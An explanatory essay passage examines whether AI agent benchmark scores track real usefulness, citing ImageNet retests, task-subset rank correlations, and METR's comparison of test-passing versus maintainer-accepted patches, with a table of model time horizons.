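Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, and an imperfect benchmark may be good enough for that. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard collections of labeled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one collection and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and accuracy gains on the old tests corresponded to larger gains on the new ones.

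Ndzomga's study of smaller task sets found a similar pattern. It used $R^2$ to measure how well these sets predicted agents' full scores, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. For agents in a new harness, the best task sets gave a rank correlation of 0.92 but an $R^2$ of only 0.65. For agents that arrived later than those used to choose the tasks, the rank correlation was 0.90 and $R^2$ was 0.71.

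On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores for agents in a new harness had an $R^2$ below zero, but their rank correlation with the actual scores stayed above 0.90. This can happen when the predictions are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose a method predicts 20%, 30% and 40% for agents that score 50%, 60% and 70%. It gets the order right, but guessing the average, 60%, for all three would be much closer.

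Ndzomga argues that rankings are also more trustworthy as evidence of real capability, because flaws that affect every agent alike don't change the order. Rankings changed little after Terminal-Bench was repaired, which supports this. However, both studies compare one set of benchmark results with another, so neither shows that the agent with the highest score is the most useful at work.

METR's merge study estimated each model's time horizon on SWE-bench Verified twice, first counting a task as done if the patch passed the tests and then only if the maintainers accepted it. The models ranked differently under the two measures.

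| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when models are judged by the tests, but ties for last when they are judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact time horizons are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks span a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. But GPT-5's drop in rank fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality, which a benchmark can't measure if it only checks whether the code works.

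Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes last or ties for last, so the tests did identify the best and worst models. A large lead on a relevant benchmark is a good reason for a buyer to try that agent first, but a small lead over a rival from another company is much weaker evidence. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work without review needs to know how often it succeeds, which a ranking can't show.

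### Are scores outrunning usefulness?

Benchmark scores may be becoming less informative as developers optimize for automatically graded tasks. METR suggested in 2025 that this optimization might make models improve faster on such tasks than at writing documentation or readable code. If so, the gap between scores and usefulness should widen over time.

The merge study weakly supports this. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between the acceptance rate and the automated score widened on Sphinx and pytest and appeared to narrow on scikit-learn.

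To show that optimization is making scores less informative, one would have to show that maintainers are accepting a smaller share of the patches that pass. A wider gap between the automated score and the share of all patches that maintainers accept isn't enough, because the gap grows with the score even when passing patches are no worse than before. If maintainers always accept 58% of passing patches, the gap is 17 points when the automated score is 40% and 29 points when it is 70%.

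METR's work on messiness found no sign that agents were improving more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier half and the tidier half, although agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout. But even the messier half is tidy compared with real work, so the performance gap could still be widening on tasks METR didn't test.

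Developers may also find ways to train models on qualities that ordinary tests miss, for example by having another model judge whether code is readable. Code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that such qualities can improve between models. There is good evidence that scores overstate how much of an agent's work people can use without changes, but no good evidence that the overstatement is growing.

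### When scores understate usefulness

A benchmark usually gives an agent one attempt and no feedback, while a user can point out a mistake and ask for another try. The averages in METR's merge study imply that about 42% of passing patches weren't good enough to merge, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. If one round of feedback led the agent to fix half of those, the acceptable share would rise from 58% to 79%. Nobody has measured the real effect of feedback in this setting, but many of the problems reported in METR's studies, such as missing documentation, seem easy to fix once someone points them out.

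Users can also supply context that a benchmark leaves out. Someone who knows why a project handles dates in an odd way can explain it to the agent in a sentence. In the study of research questions, a supervisor might have stopped the agents on the first day and told them to use better data. Kirgis and colleagues gave no such guidance because they wanted to know what agents could do alone.

People can also choose which jobs to hand over. An agent that fails half of a benchmark's tasks may still save a lot of time if its user can predict which half. Some developers in METR's second trial had started choosing different tasks to suit AI's strengths.

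An unfinished patch can also be useful. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that making an agent's patch mergeable would take a person 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if the patch had already passed the tests. The original programmers took about 78 minutes per issue. These estimates suggest that starting from the agent's patch would save time even though no patch was ready to merge, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in METR's first trial. However, METR calls the estimates very rough, and they cover only the repairs. A developer also has to write the request, wait for the agent and read unfamiliar code, and may lose time on useless attempts.

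A better test would follow each piece of work until it is finished. METR proposes measuring how long it takes to finish a patch with an agent and how long it takes a person. The agent would then get credit for improving after feedback, but the measurement should also include the time people spend giving that feedback.
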